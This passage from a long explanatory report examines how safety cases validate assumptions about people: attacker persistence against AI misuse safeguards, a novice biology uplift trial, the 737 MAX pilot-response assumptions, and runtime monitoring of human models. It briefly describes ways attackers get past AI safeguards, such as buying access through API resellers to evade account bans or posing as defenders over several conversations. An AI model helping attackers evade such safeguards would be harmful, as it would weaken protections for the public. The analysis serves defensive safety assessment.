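The risk estimate also depends on the shape of the distribution of attackers' patience. Suppose 90% of attackers have a mean patience of 2 weeks and the other 10% have a mean of 22 weeks, for an overall mean of 4. At 12 weeks, 6% are still willing, close to the 5% in the table. If the developer doubles the time needed to 24 weeks, only 0.25% remain under the simple exponential, but 3.4% of the mixed group do. Stronger safeguards mostly deter people who would soon have given up anyway, and the determined minority accounts for nearly all of the remaining risk. An expert asked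 about the typical attacker may say little about that minority.

Clymer and colleagues propose to get these estimates from expert surveys, but it is hard to see how a developer could check them. People who plan mass harm are rare and secretive, and those who give up quickly may never attract attention.

### Novices in a laboratory

One large experiment provides evidence about the time-cost curve. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants worked alone on tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half could use only ordinary internet resources. The others could also use leading AI models from Anthropic,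 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers to block their questions.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. In the model's terms, these rates are estimates of the chance of success after eight weeks with an unprotected assistant and with no assistant. They suggest that the assistant added little risk for safeguards to remove.

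But so few people finished that the experiment could not rule out a substantial effect. When Hong, Kleinman and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further in most of the procedures, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The safety case assumes that the assistant helps by saving time, so a small difference in how many people finish within eight weeks could become larger if they kept going.

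The trial also somewhat supports the assumption that red-team members outperform novices. Participants often failed to get accurate, usable help from models that do very well on biology tests, and those who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. A skilled red team would probably get better help from the same models. But the trial used models from mid-2025. Newer models may make fewer mistakes and require less skill to use, so the same novices could do much better with them.

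The participants were far more persistent than the attackers in the example above. Only 25 of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions, so 84% lasted the full eight weeks. The exponential model with a mean patience of 4 weeks predicts that only 14% would last that long, and it would need a mean of about 45 weeks to match the trial. Students in an organised study with a laboratory provided are a poor guide to how long a criminal would work alone. Still, this result would be a reason to ask for evidence if anyone proposed 4 weeks as a cautious estimate for an attacker.

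### Attackers who go elsewhere

An attacker who finds one assistant too hard to misuse may switch to another. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to the wide availability of hacking frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". This software, originally built for red teams, lets AI agents carry out attacks. The agency added that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) advises organisations on how to protect themselves.

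The NCSC's account doesn't show that safeguards drove attackers to open models, which may have been cheaper. It also concerns cybercriminals, many of them experienced, rather than novices trying to cause a catastrophe. But it shows that attackers have alternatives, which changes the calculation. If an open model without safeguards would let the attackers in the example finish in 5 weeks, and their mean patience is 4 weeks, 29% would be willing to spend that long. The safeguards on the first assistant would then reduce the share who succeed from 37% to 29%, not to 5%.

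The developer's safety case could still be sound. It only has to show how much harm the assistant adds, and in this example the protected assistant adds none because the open model is faster. A company could therefore show that its product is safe by this standard while the total risk keeps growing. Regulators who want to know the total risk would have to assess it separately.

The resellers are a problem for a different part of the argument, the time that the developer adds for account bans. The developer assumes that a banned attacker needs considerable effort to return. If attackers can buy access through somebody else's account, a ban may delay them much less than the red team's results suggest.

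### Can an AI help defenders without helping attackers?

Safeguards would be easier to design if an AI could give advice that was useful only for defence. A chatbot often can't tell whether somebody who asks about an attack wants to prevent it or carry it out. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, prove that in one kind of game such advice can't fully succeed. Their main theorem says that three conditions can't all hold:

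- The AI's advice always lets the defender work out her best plan.
- In at least one game, the advice is not enough for the attacker to work out his.
- The AI can't tell the two apart, so both receive the same advice.

The proof uses the fact that each side's best plan contains information about the other's. Suppose a defender has one guard for two doors in a zero-sum game, and she loses 3 if a raid succeeds at door A and 1 if it succeeds at door B. Her best plan is to guard A 75% of the time, which makes her average loss 0.75 whichever door is raided. From this plan, the attacker can infer that both doors are worth raiding and that he should make her average loss the same wherever she puts the guard. If he raids A with probability y, then 3y = 1 − y, so y is 25%. In a game with thousands of options, finding either plan from scratch may be too hard for both players. But once the attacker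 has the defender's plan, he can find his own by solving linear equations.

The theorem assumes that the game is zero-sum and generic, which excludes certain rare ties. It also assumes that the attacker can solve every problem the defender can, as well as problems about as hard as solving linear equations, and that the defender has no secret, such as a decryption key, that would let only her read the advice. The result is interesting only if finding a best plan from scratch is harder than solving linear equations, which theorists believe but have not proved.

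"Harm" also has a narrow meaning here: the attacker learns his best plan, whether or not the defender ends up worse off. In the example, a defender who follows the advice loses 0.75 on average whatever the attacker does. The danger is mainly to people who haven't seen the advice or can't act on it, such as a company that hasn't yet fixed a flaw when instructions for finding it are published.

Mattsson and colleagues also show that partial disclosure sometimes avoids the trade-off. In one of their games, an AI that publishes everything it knows leaves the defender's average payoff at 1/2. If it publishes only the facts that she can use and the attacker can't, her payoff rises to 3/4, but the AI has to know which facts those are.

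In other games, a helpful AI makes the defender worse off because the attacker knows that it exists. Suppose half of all defenders are strong and half are weak, and attackers can't tell them apart, so they launch minor attacks on everyone and each defender's payoff is 2. An AI that can prove a defender is strong will do so, and attackers then leave her alone, which raises her payoff to 3. But attackers can infer that any defender without such proof is weak, and they launch major attacks on the weak defenders, whose payoff drops to −10. The average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. The AI could prevent this by committing in advance to say nothing about any defender.

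The theorem assumes that attackers are at least as capable as defenders, while the misuse safety case by Clymer and colleagues assumes that attackers are novices. If defenders are more skilled than attackers, an AI might be able to give advice that only defenders can use, and the theorem would not rule this out. Defenders could lose that advantage if a novice can ask another AI model to explain the advice.

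Developers can also stop relying on the third condition by checking who their users are. Some already limit their newest models to approved organisations at first. Mattsson and colleagues suggest that an AI could also ask follow-up questions that a real defender would find easier to answer. Both methods work only while passing as a defender is more trouble for an attacker than the advice is worth. An attacker who wants the advice badly enough may behave well for several conversations before asking for it.

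## How are assumptions about people tested before a system is used?

Real attackers don't volunteer for experiments, but pilots, drivers and supervisors do. A developer can audit an assumption about how they will respond in four steps:

1. Write the assumption so that an observation could show it to be false. "Supervisors will notice dangerous actions" is too vague. "Supervisors stop at least 95% of dangerous commands within a minute" could turn out to be wrong.
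2. List the people and conditions it covers, including people who are tired, new to the job or busy with something else.
3. Test those people with the whole system present, including every alarm and distraction that would accompany the real event.
4. State how high the failure rate could still be, given the number of trials.

Aviation has used such tests for decades, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a test leaves out part of the system.

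### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which brought the nose down by tilting the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS acted when either of the aircraft's two sensors showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, so one faulty sensor could set it off. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

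The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing judged the danger of MCAS activating by mistake. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the resulting movement and counter it without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away the extra force on the controls and follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which involves disconnecting the electric trim with two cutout switches and then trimming by hand.

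Boeing used these assumptions to rate the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The rating determines how reliable the equipment has to be. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance, allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. It also says that no single failure may lead to a catastrophe.

Boeing tested its assumptions about pilots in a simulator. Engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, and the pilots felt heavier controls, saw the trim wheel turn and noticed the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to evaluate how pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause. But the cause also affects what else pilots see and hear, so a single test of the movement, though it seems efficient, doesn't reproduce every fault that could trigger MCAS. The simulator tests left out the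 other effects of a faulty sensor, which makes the control column shake to warn of a stall and triggers alerts that airspeed and altitude readings differ between the two sides of the cockpit.

The NTSB compared Boeing's assumptions with three real flights on which a sensor gave a false reading.

| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | Countered several movements, then used the cutout switches, switched the trim back on, and cut it out again when the problem returned | Landed safely |
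| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | Countered more than 20 movements in six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few | 189 people died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | Partly countered the first movement, apparently used the cutout switches after the second, and later apparently switched the trim back on | 157 people died |

The three crews responded differently from one another, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. Even the crew that landed safely used the cutout switches only after several stabilizer movements. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts might affect pilots. The three flights show that Boeing could not count on an immediate response, but they aren't enough to separate the effect of the alerts from that of training or experience, which the NTSB also mentions.

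Boeing's assumptions would also have failed the first step of the audit, because "readily recognisable" has no time limit or failure rate. FAA guidance at the time told manufacturers to assume that pilots would act immediately to reduce the forces on the controls. Boeing could therefore treat this claim about pilots as an accepted premise. It told the NTSB that it used the same assumptions for all its aircraft models.

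The assessment process also made it easy to miss the combined effect of several changes. In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, repeated the simulator assessment and kept the same rating. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) was written by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators. It found that the rules for modified aircraft dealt well with separate changes but did not adequately address cumulative effects, interactions between systems, or human factors.

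### Response times depend on the situation

Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024), in *Human Factors Information and Processes*, reviewed the evidence on pilot response times for the FAA and found little that engineers could put directly into a safety analysis. In simulator studies of one aircraft around 1980, pilots needed two or three seconds to detect an urgent alert, five or six to decide what to do and one or two to start doing it, and the researchers concluded that designers should allow eight to eleven seconds.

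In a later study of a collision warning system, pilots responded in less than two seconds on average. They had already known about the other aircraft for 40 seconds, and they received several warnings during the session.

Another experiment tested how pilots respond when the autopilot does something unexpected. During a descent that air traffic control had ordered, the autopilot levelled off by itself to keep the aircraft from going too fast. Only 7 of 16 pilots worked out what was happening and reduced speed, and they took 18 seconds on average. When the researchers added a cue showing the conflict between the pilot's settings and the autopilot, all the pilots responded appropriately.

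Response times ranged from under 2 seconds to 18, and in one case more than half the pilots failed. A response time measured with one set of cues may therefore be badly wrong for another, which is why the third step of the audit requires testing the whole system. Cardosi and colleagues add that even a good simulator result is a "best case", because fatigue, workload and many other factors affect pilots in real operations.

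### Which people should take part?

Experts process information differently from novices, so Cardosi and colleagues warn that professional test pilots are not the best guide to what ordinary airline pilots will do. *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025), from GAMA, a trade association of aircraft manufacturers, recommends including some pilots with close to the minimum flying hours for the aircraft and some with more than 3,000. Training before the test should not emphasise one failure so much that pilots expect it, since a pilot who practised a runaway stabiliser that morning will probably recognise one in the afternoon.

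Including pilots from foreign airlines is more controversial. A US law passed in December 2020 requires some FAA evaluations to include them, but several of the FAA staff whom Cardosi and colleagues interviewed objected that differences in training, language and culture make the results harder to interpret. Cardosi and colleagues cite a study which found that pilots who spoke English as a second language took longer to respond to malfunctions because they had trouble with technical words.

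The objection is fair if the test is meant to find out whether the design or the training caused a mistake. But an aircraft's safety rating covers everyone who will fly it, and both crews who died flew for airlines outside the United States. If some pilots respond more slowly, leaving them out of the test only makes the result look more consistent. The manufacturer should instead change the design, improve the training or narrow its claim about who can fly the aircraft safely.

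### How many trials are enough?

Suppose nobody fails in n independent trials. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is about 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | The failure rate could still be as high as |
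|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million |

(The shortcut is too rough for the first two rows, which use the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n).)

GAMA recommends that certification tests use three to five flight crews. This is a good way to find common problems. If a display confuses 40% of crews, there is a 92% chance that it will confuse at least one of five crews. But if it confuses 5% of crews, the chance is only 23%, so five successes don't show that pilots almost always respond correctly.

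A "major" rating can require far stronger evidence. Suppose a malfunction occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and causes a catastrophe whenever the crew fails to respond as assumed. To keep catastrophes to one in a billion flight hours, crews may fail at most once in 10,000 malfunctions. Supporting that figure would take 30,000 trials without a crew failure, 6,000 times as many as in a test with five crews.

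Better equipment reduces the number of trials needed. If engineers make the malfunction a hundred times rarer, crews can be allowed to fail once in 100 times, and 300 trials without a failure are enough. This is a strong argument for the Joint Authorities Technical Review's advice to remove hazards through design and rely as little as possible on pilots. The same argument applies to AI agents, since a developer who makes dangerous actions rarer needs less evidence about the people who are supposed to stop those actions.

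The 3/n rule is also easy to misuse. If 30 people each complete 100 trials, the developer has 3,000 results, but they may not be independent. In the extreme case, some people always fail and others never do. The test then contains only 30 independent observations, and the bound is about 10%, not 0.1%. A single failure also raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or about 0.16% for 3,000 independent trials. If the developer fixes the cause of the failure, it can't delete that failure from the results, because the changed system needs its own trials.

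### What has the FAA changed?

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in 2019. It asked the FAA to make Boeing reassess the 737 MAX with all possible alerts taken into account, to require the same for other airliners, and to notify foreign regulators. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots and to write those methods into its rules. Finally, it asked the FAA to set standards for systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first, and then to require those systems on airliners.

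The FAA approved changes to the 737 MAX's design and pilot training in November 2020, before letting the plane return to service, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. A law passed the following month required the FAA to review and update its guidance on how pilots interact with aircraft. The Department of Transportation later testified that the FAA had completed a preliminary review of its assumptions about how pilots respond.

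Progress on the general methods has been slower. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a new rule for large aircraft, lists the NTSB recommendations it addresses, and none of the seven is among them. The accompanying guidance does cover some of the same problems. Under it, manufacturers should verify that crews will recognise a warning and can reasonably be expected to act in time. They should also consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, and how the number of failures might affect the crew.

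However, the same FAA guidance says that estimating the probability of crew errors is not currently feasible. If a warning is recognisable and the workload isn't excessive, manufacturers may treat the crew's response as successful in the analysis. In the calculation above, this amounts to setting the crew's failure rate to zero. The FAA's concern about invented numbers is reasonable, but zero is also an estimate, and the most optimistic one possible. A better part of the guidance says that when manufacturers can't validate a critical assumption, they should build extra caution into the analysis or the design.

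Work on alerts had barely started five years after the NTSB's report. In October 2024, an FAA advisory subcommittee was still urging that research on advanced alerting systems begin as soon as possible (REDAC, 2024). The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) acknowledges that traditional methods of assessing failures "do not consider the range of pilot behavior and performance". The FAA's list of guidance, *Human Factors in Aircraft Certification Service (AIR)*, was last updated in September 2025 and has no document devoted to validating assumptions about pilots' responses. However, the list is not fully up to date, because it still shows the old version of the guidance on safety assessments.

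### Models that fit any result

Some models of human behaviour would pass any test because they can fit whatever people do. In a quantal-response model, a person adds random noise to the value of each action and picks the action with the highest total. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2008) that if a modeller is free to choose the distribution of the noise, the model can fit any pattern of behaviour in a game. This remains true under some strong restrictions on the noise.

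In a model, waiting might be worth 4 units more to a pedestrian than stepping out. If 30% of pedestrians step out, the modeller can fit that result by choosing noise that favours stepping out by more than 4 units 30% of the time. The modeller can fit a rate of 90% in the same way. Because the model can fit either result, a good fit is no evidence that it will predict what people do at another crossing.

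The model becomes testable when the modeller fixes the noise and the payoffs in advance and then changes the situation. Suppose waiting is worth 1 unit more than stepping out, and 27% of pedestrians step out. With the usual form of noise, this implies a rationality parameter of 1. If a change to the crossing raises the advantage of waiting to 2 units, the model predicts that 12% will step out. If 27% still do, the prediction is wrong. Because the security-game experiments used this form of noise, they could show that the model often failed to match people's choices.

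The difficulty with a worst-case limit, such as the hardest braking assumed of the car in front, is choosing the value and deciding how much evidence it needs. IEEE 3321-2024, a recommended practice (IEEE, 2025), addresses this for the assumptions about other road users that developers must make under IEEE 2846. It covers how to choose reasonably foreseeable values for a given traffic scenario, update them as the scenario develops, and validate the choice by analysing the safety model's output.

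Developers could analyze the model's output to check whether a car that assumes harder braking, and so keeps a longer gap, still drives acceptably and avoids more collisions in test scenarios. But to learn how often real drivers brake harder than the assumed limit, they also need recordings of real drivers, including in emergencies. The Aachen campus footage contained no emergencies.

### Measuring people and the system together

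A developer can sometimes avoid separately assuming how people will respond by testing the system together with the people who use it. In January 2026, *The Lancet* published results from a randomised trial by Gommers and colleagues of AI-supported breast cancer screening in about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists read one group's mammograms with help from AI, while two radiologists read each mammogram in the other group without AI.

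Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference was not statistically significant.

These figures include every case in which a radiologist wrongly trusted the AI or wrongly ignored it. The researchers measured how many cancers the radiologists and the AI found together, so they didn't need to estimate how often either mistake happened. If they had tested only the AI's accuracy, they would have had to assume what radiologists do with its advice, much as Boeing had to assume in its analysis what pilots do when the stabiliser moves.

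The result applies to the radiologists, software and screening programme in the trial. It could change after a software update, or if radiologists come to rely more on the AI over several years. The method also works best for fairly common errors. Radiologists without AI missed about a quarter of the cancers, so a large trial could detect an improvement. Even if none of the roughly 53,000 women in the AI group had suffered some rarer harm, its rate could still be as high as 1 in 18,000. Researchers could safely compare AI-supported screening with ordinary screening, but no one would give half of all airline crews a faulty sensor to test how they respond.

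### Can simulated people replace real ones?

A developer may be able to run 300 million trials with simulated people, but the resulting bound on the failure rate applies only to the simulation. If researchers also run 3,000 trials with real people and the simulation predicts every response correctly, the 3/n rule implies that it could still be wrong about one real person in 1,000. The failure rate among real people is at most the simulated rate plus the rate at which the simulation is wrong, so adding more simulated trials can't lower the bound below about 1 in 1,000.

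Assumptions about people can be tested in simulation, but existing simulations of people are not very accurate. Cardosi and colleagues conclude that, despite many attempts to model pilots, no valid method can reliably predict their behaviour in real operations. Inala and colleagues tested a shield, which overrides a controller's unsafe actions. It had no collisions with simulated drivers but was less safe with 18 real ones. Language models can now imitate people in far more varied situations, but in experiments by Carro and colleagues, AI judges responded to debate differently from human judges.

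Simulated people are more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out, because a simulation that finds none may have left out an important mistake. If a simulated pilot confuses two alerts, engineers can check whether real pilots do the same, and they may find the fault long before they have an aircraft to test. GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) sets out a method for predicting crew errors during design. Such predictions can help a developer choose the most difficult conditions for its limited number of real trials.

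### Who should carry out the audit?

Manufacturers do most of this testing. They have the simulators and know their systems best, but they lose money if a test shows that an aircraft needs a redesign. Cardosi and colleagues found that manufacturers sometimes record pilots' response times and errors but treat the data as proprietary and rarely publish them. Other engineers therefore can't check the results or use them to avoid the same mistakes.

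Manufacturers are also helping to write the methods. After the 737 MAX accidents, the trade association GAMA asked a working group of experts from its member companies to advise regulators on human factors. A Boeing employee chaired the group when it published its advice on selecting pilots. The advice is sensible, and it leaves regulators to judge whether the scenarios and the pilots are adequate. But the companies have to pay for the crews, so a target of only three to five also benefits them.

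AI developers are in a similar position. Anthropic designed and ran the planted-command study that it used to justify auto mode. It deserves credit, though, for publishing a result that made its earlier safeguard look bad. An outside auditor could improve such studies without running them. It could record the assumption and the definition of failure before the first trial, choose some scenarios without telling the developer, and require the developer to report every result.

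The Joint Authorities Technical Review shows that an outside audit can work. Its team spent two weeks examining Boeing's compliance documents, with the company's cooperation, and identified guidance on pilots' reaction times that needed updating. But the review began only after 346 people had died. A committee proposed involving outsiders earlier, in advice that the FAA (2022) published with its replies. Manufacturers would give airlines the assumptions behind their safety assessments, and airlines would report whether their pilots behave as expected. Airlines would then know what to look for from the first flight, and the manufacturer could correct a false assumption before it caused an accident.

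## Can a running system tell that its model of people is wrong?

Tests before launch can't cover everything people will do, so engineers also build systems that check their assumptions while running. A robot can compare a person's movements with its predictions and react within seconds, while a company can count surprising events across a fleet, which may take weeks or years.

### Losing confidence in a prediction

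A robot that uses noisy rationality to predict a person needs a value for her rationality parameter β. The method in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* treats β as unknown and repeats four steps as the robot moves:

1. The software keeps a list of about ten possible values of β, each with a probability.
2. It observes the person's next movement. It multiplies the probability of each β by the chance that someone with that β would have moved this way, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
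3. It predicts where she will be under each β and averages the predictions, using the new probabilities as weights. If low values of β have become more likely, the prediction spreads over more of the floor.
4. It plans a new route and rejects any point where the chance of a collision is above 1%.

A low β doesn't necessarily mean the person is behaving irrationally. In one of the paper's tests, people walked around a coffee spill that wasn't on the robot's map.

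In 2018, the researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. With the spill on the floor, a quadcopter that updated β almost always kept a safe distance. It didn't come as close to people as versions with a fixed high or low β, and it reached its destination sooner. When people headed for a place the robot didn't know about, all the versions kept similar distances, but the updating one was several seconds faster. The researchers also flew a small real drone around a person. These were early demonstrations, and the replayed walkers in the simulations couldn't react to the quadcopter.

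The software also applies the 1% limit to each moment separately, so the risk over a whole route can exceed 1%. A route with ten moments at 0.9% each would pass, although its total risk could be as high as 9%. The paper acknowledges that this is optimistic and relies on replanning to correct it.

### What can go wrong before the third surprise?

Suppose a car's software has only two models of a pedestrian on the pavement. In the trusted model she usually keeps walking straight, and in the vague one she is as likely to drift towards the kerb as not. She drifts, which has a probability of 0.1 under the trusted model and 0.5 under the vague one. If the software's trust in the first model was 95%, it becomes

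0.95 × 0.1 / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 79%.

Each further drift divides the odds in favour of the trusted model by five. Suppose also that she has a 0.1% chance of ending up in the car's path under the trusted model and a 15% chance under the vague one. The combined prediction changes like this:

| Drifts observed | Trust in the first model | Predicted chance that she enters the car's path |
|---|---|---|
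| 0 | 95% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 79% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 43% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 13% | 13.0% |

A car with the quadcopter's 1% limit would respond after the first drift. With a limit of 10%, the level at which Lu and colleagues' planner applies its heavy penalty, it would respond only after the third. At one observation every 0.45 seconds, three observations take about 1.4 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h covers 19 metres. By the earlier braking figures, it needs another 21 metres to stop. If she was 30 metres ahead when she began to drift, the car could have stopped in time by braking then, but after the third observation it is too late.

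A long period of normal behaviour makes the problem worse. Each time she walks straight, the odds in favour of the trusted model rise by a factor of 1.8, so seven ordinary movements raise trust in it from 95% to 99.9%. Three drifts then reduce that trust only to 90%, and five drifts bring it below 50%. The quadcopter's software limits this effect by slowly evening out its probabilities between observations, so that old evidence counts for less.

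*Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* calculates how quickly such an update could work at best. In its example, a robot in a simulated bookshop expects a person to walk to the door. If the robot starts with even odds that this model is right, it needs at least 0.9 to 2.72 seconds to become 90% sure that the model is wrong, depending on where she starts. It can detect the error sooner if she starts in the open space near the door, where she can reveal it by walking away, than if she starts in a cramped corner, where every way out is also a plausible route to the door. These times are minimums because the calculation assumes that she makes the most revealing movements possible. They are longer if the robot starts with more trust in its model.

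The same paper shows that an automated car can crash if it commits too early to one prediction of what a driver will do. In its simulations, the car is turning left while an oncoming driver may either turn or go straight. The car starts by treating the two as equally likely and plans for both up to a set time, then plans only for the likelier one. When it committed after a third of a second, a time chosen by rule of thumb, the two cars overlapped by 0.76 metres on average, which means they crashed. When it waited for the longest time that learning the driver's intention should take, they stayed 0.55 metres apart on average. The car that waited also made more progress than one that planned for both possibilities throughout. But the distances varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.77 metres, so some runs were probably much closer. The calculated waiting time also depends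 on a human model, since the calculation ignores any driver action with a probability below 0.27.

### Guarding against a bad starting guess

The update can also fail if none of the software's models is right. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that expects a person to walk to one of two places, but she walks straight between them towards a third. An ordinary Bayesian predictor gives too little probability to the space in front of her, so the robot collides with her.

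Their alternative uses probabilities only to divide her possible actions into likely and unlikely ones. The robot avoids everywhere she could reach through likely actions, regardless of which of them are more probable. It also predicts how its estimate would change along each path, since that affects which actions count as likely next. In the example, walking straight ahead counts as likely, so the robot leaves room for it. The researchers also demonstrated this with a real wheeled robot and a human participant.

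The result is a compromise between a full worst-case set and a probabilistic prediction. The proof holds even if the robot's starting guess is wrong, as long as every action that is likely given her real intentions also counts as likely under the robot's current estimate. The guarantee does not cover actions that are unlikely even given her real intentions.

Starting with too little trust can also make a robot too cautious. Bansal and colleagues consider a robot that is 90% sure a person moves at random when she is walking almost straight. It needs 3.2 to 11.2 seconds to become 90% sure of the truth, and until then it gives her more space than she needs.

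### Looking up the answer in advance

Computing a new reachable set each time confidence changes can take too long for a moving car. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, train a neural network beforehand to represent a family of reachable sets, indexed by the other driver's starting speed and the range of steering and acceleration she might use. When confidence falls, the software widens that range and looks up the matching set. Checking for a collision takes 0.0037 seconds on average.

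They tested it on two scenes from nuScenes, a collection of recorded traffic, where the learned predictor Trajectron++ makes mistakes. In one, a driver makes a U-turn from the rightmost lane while an automated car approaches at 21 metres per second. With the raw predictions, the car detects the danger 10 metres before the stop line. Even braking at 10 metres per second squared, it needs 22 metres to stop, so it enters the junction and hits the other car. With the confidence update, it detects the danger two seconds earlier, 52 metres before the line, and can stop in time by braking at a comfortable 4.2 metres per second squared.

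In the other scene, a driver runs a stop sign while the cars around her stay still. Trajectron++ uses those cars as evidence that she will stay still too. The confidence update gives the automated car 48 metres of warning instead of 6.

Two seconds is a large improvement, but the result is weak evidence that the method would work in ordinary traffic. Nakamura and Bansal chose two scenes in which they expected the predictor to fail, and adjusted the lowest confidence level by hand until the car was safe in both without being too cautious. These scenes don't show how often the car would brake unnecessarily elsewhere. The neural network also only approximates the reachable sets, so a proof of safety would need a bound on its errors.

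### When noticing is not enough

All these methods work only if a person visibly deviates from the model before she is in danger. The woman at the red light gives no such warning before she steps into the road. An attacker can also hide a deviation on purpose. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* computes the walk that keeps an observer uncertain longest, which is a zigzag.

The robot also needs something safe to do once its confidence falls. A quadcopter can often move aside or hover, but a car in the middle of a junction may have no safe place to stop.

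Even a good fallback can disrupt the people around it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) warn in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that remedial actions can introduce new hazards. They cite dozens of reports from San Francisco of robotaxis obstructing emergency responders. Such a car may be safe by its own measure because it hits nobody, even while it blocks an ambulance. Pedestrians may also learn to exploit a car that slows down for anyone who moves strangely.

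### Alarms for a whole fleet

By combining data from many encounters, a company can detect problems that no single car could. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement attached to a claim in the safety case, with a threshold that the measurement will cross only if the claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that a car stays at least one metre from pedestrians. If one car often gets closer than that, its sensors may be dirty, but if the whole fleet does, something is probably wrong with the design or the safety case.

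That alarm doesn't show whether the cars or the pedestrians have changed. An indicator attached to a named assumption about people is more useful. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) extends a safety-case tool so that engineers can link indicators to particular assumptions as well as to claims and evidence. For the red-light crossing, the company could count how often a waiting pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop. If that count triggers an alarm, engineers know which assumption has failed and which guarantees depend on it.

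Suppose the safety case allows this to happen with one waiting pedestrian in 10,000, and the fleet passes 10,000 of them a day. The company then expects seven cases a week and sets the alarm at 14. Chance alone would set it off about once every year and a half. If the true rate doubles, the alarm has a 54% chance of going off each week, so the company will probably know within two weeks. But if the safety case allows only one in a million, the fleet needs 100 weeks to collect as much evidence as it would have collected in one.

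Each of those cases is also a possible collision. Safety engineers call a count of them a lagging indicator because it records what has already gone wrong. UL 4600 also requires leading indicators, which give warning before a serious loss. For example, the company could count pedestrians who put a foot in the road and pull it back. They are presumably more common than pedestrians who step out, so a change would show up sooner, but the count helps only if it rises and falls with the number who step out.

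Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, examine how the whole arrangement could fail. A claim can be false while its indicator looks fine. Even when the alarm works, a company may be too late in taking the action needed, which might be slowing its cars, keeping them out of some areas or grounding the fleet. Ratiu and colleagues propose additional indicators to check the existing ones, such as an alarm for any serious loss that no lower-level indicator had signalled. This is a good way to find gaps, but it sometimes finds them only after someone has been hurt.

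Indicators can track only assumptions that somebody has written down. *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Post, Woods and IJtsma, 2025) describes a way to find more of them. Designers or outside evaluators use two diagrams to examine how a system's features help people anticipate and control it in various scenarios. They record the resulting claims about people and the context in which each claim holds. They repeat the process at planned times to update the safety case, and whenever a signal suggests that an assumption no longer holds. For the 737 MAX, the flight before the Lion Air accident could have been such a signal, because its crew didn't respond as Boeing had assumed.

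### Changes that are too slow to notice

Suppose a supervisor's catch rate starts at 90% and falls by 2% of its value each month as she loses skill. After two years it is 55%. If the company tests her with 100 planted errors a month, her score will vary by about three percentage points through luck, which hides a monthly fall of less than two. An alarm that compares each month with the one before may never go off. To catch the decline, the company would have to compare her score with her original one, which many companies never measured.

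Without planted errors, a supervisor's loss of skill may stay hidden until the machine fails, because as long as the machine works well, the results stay good whether or not she could still correct it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people who learn a task with an AI agent may not develop the expertise they would need to take over from it in the first place.

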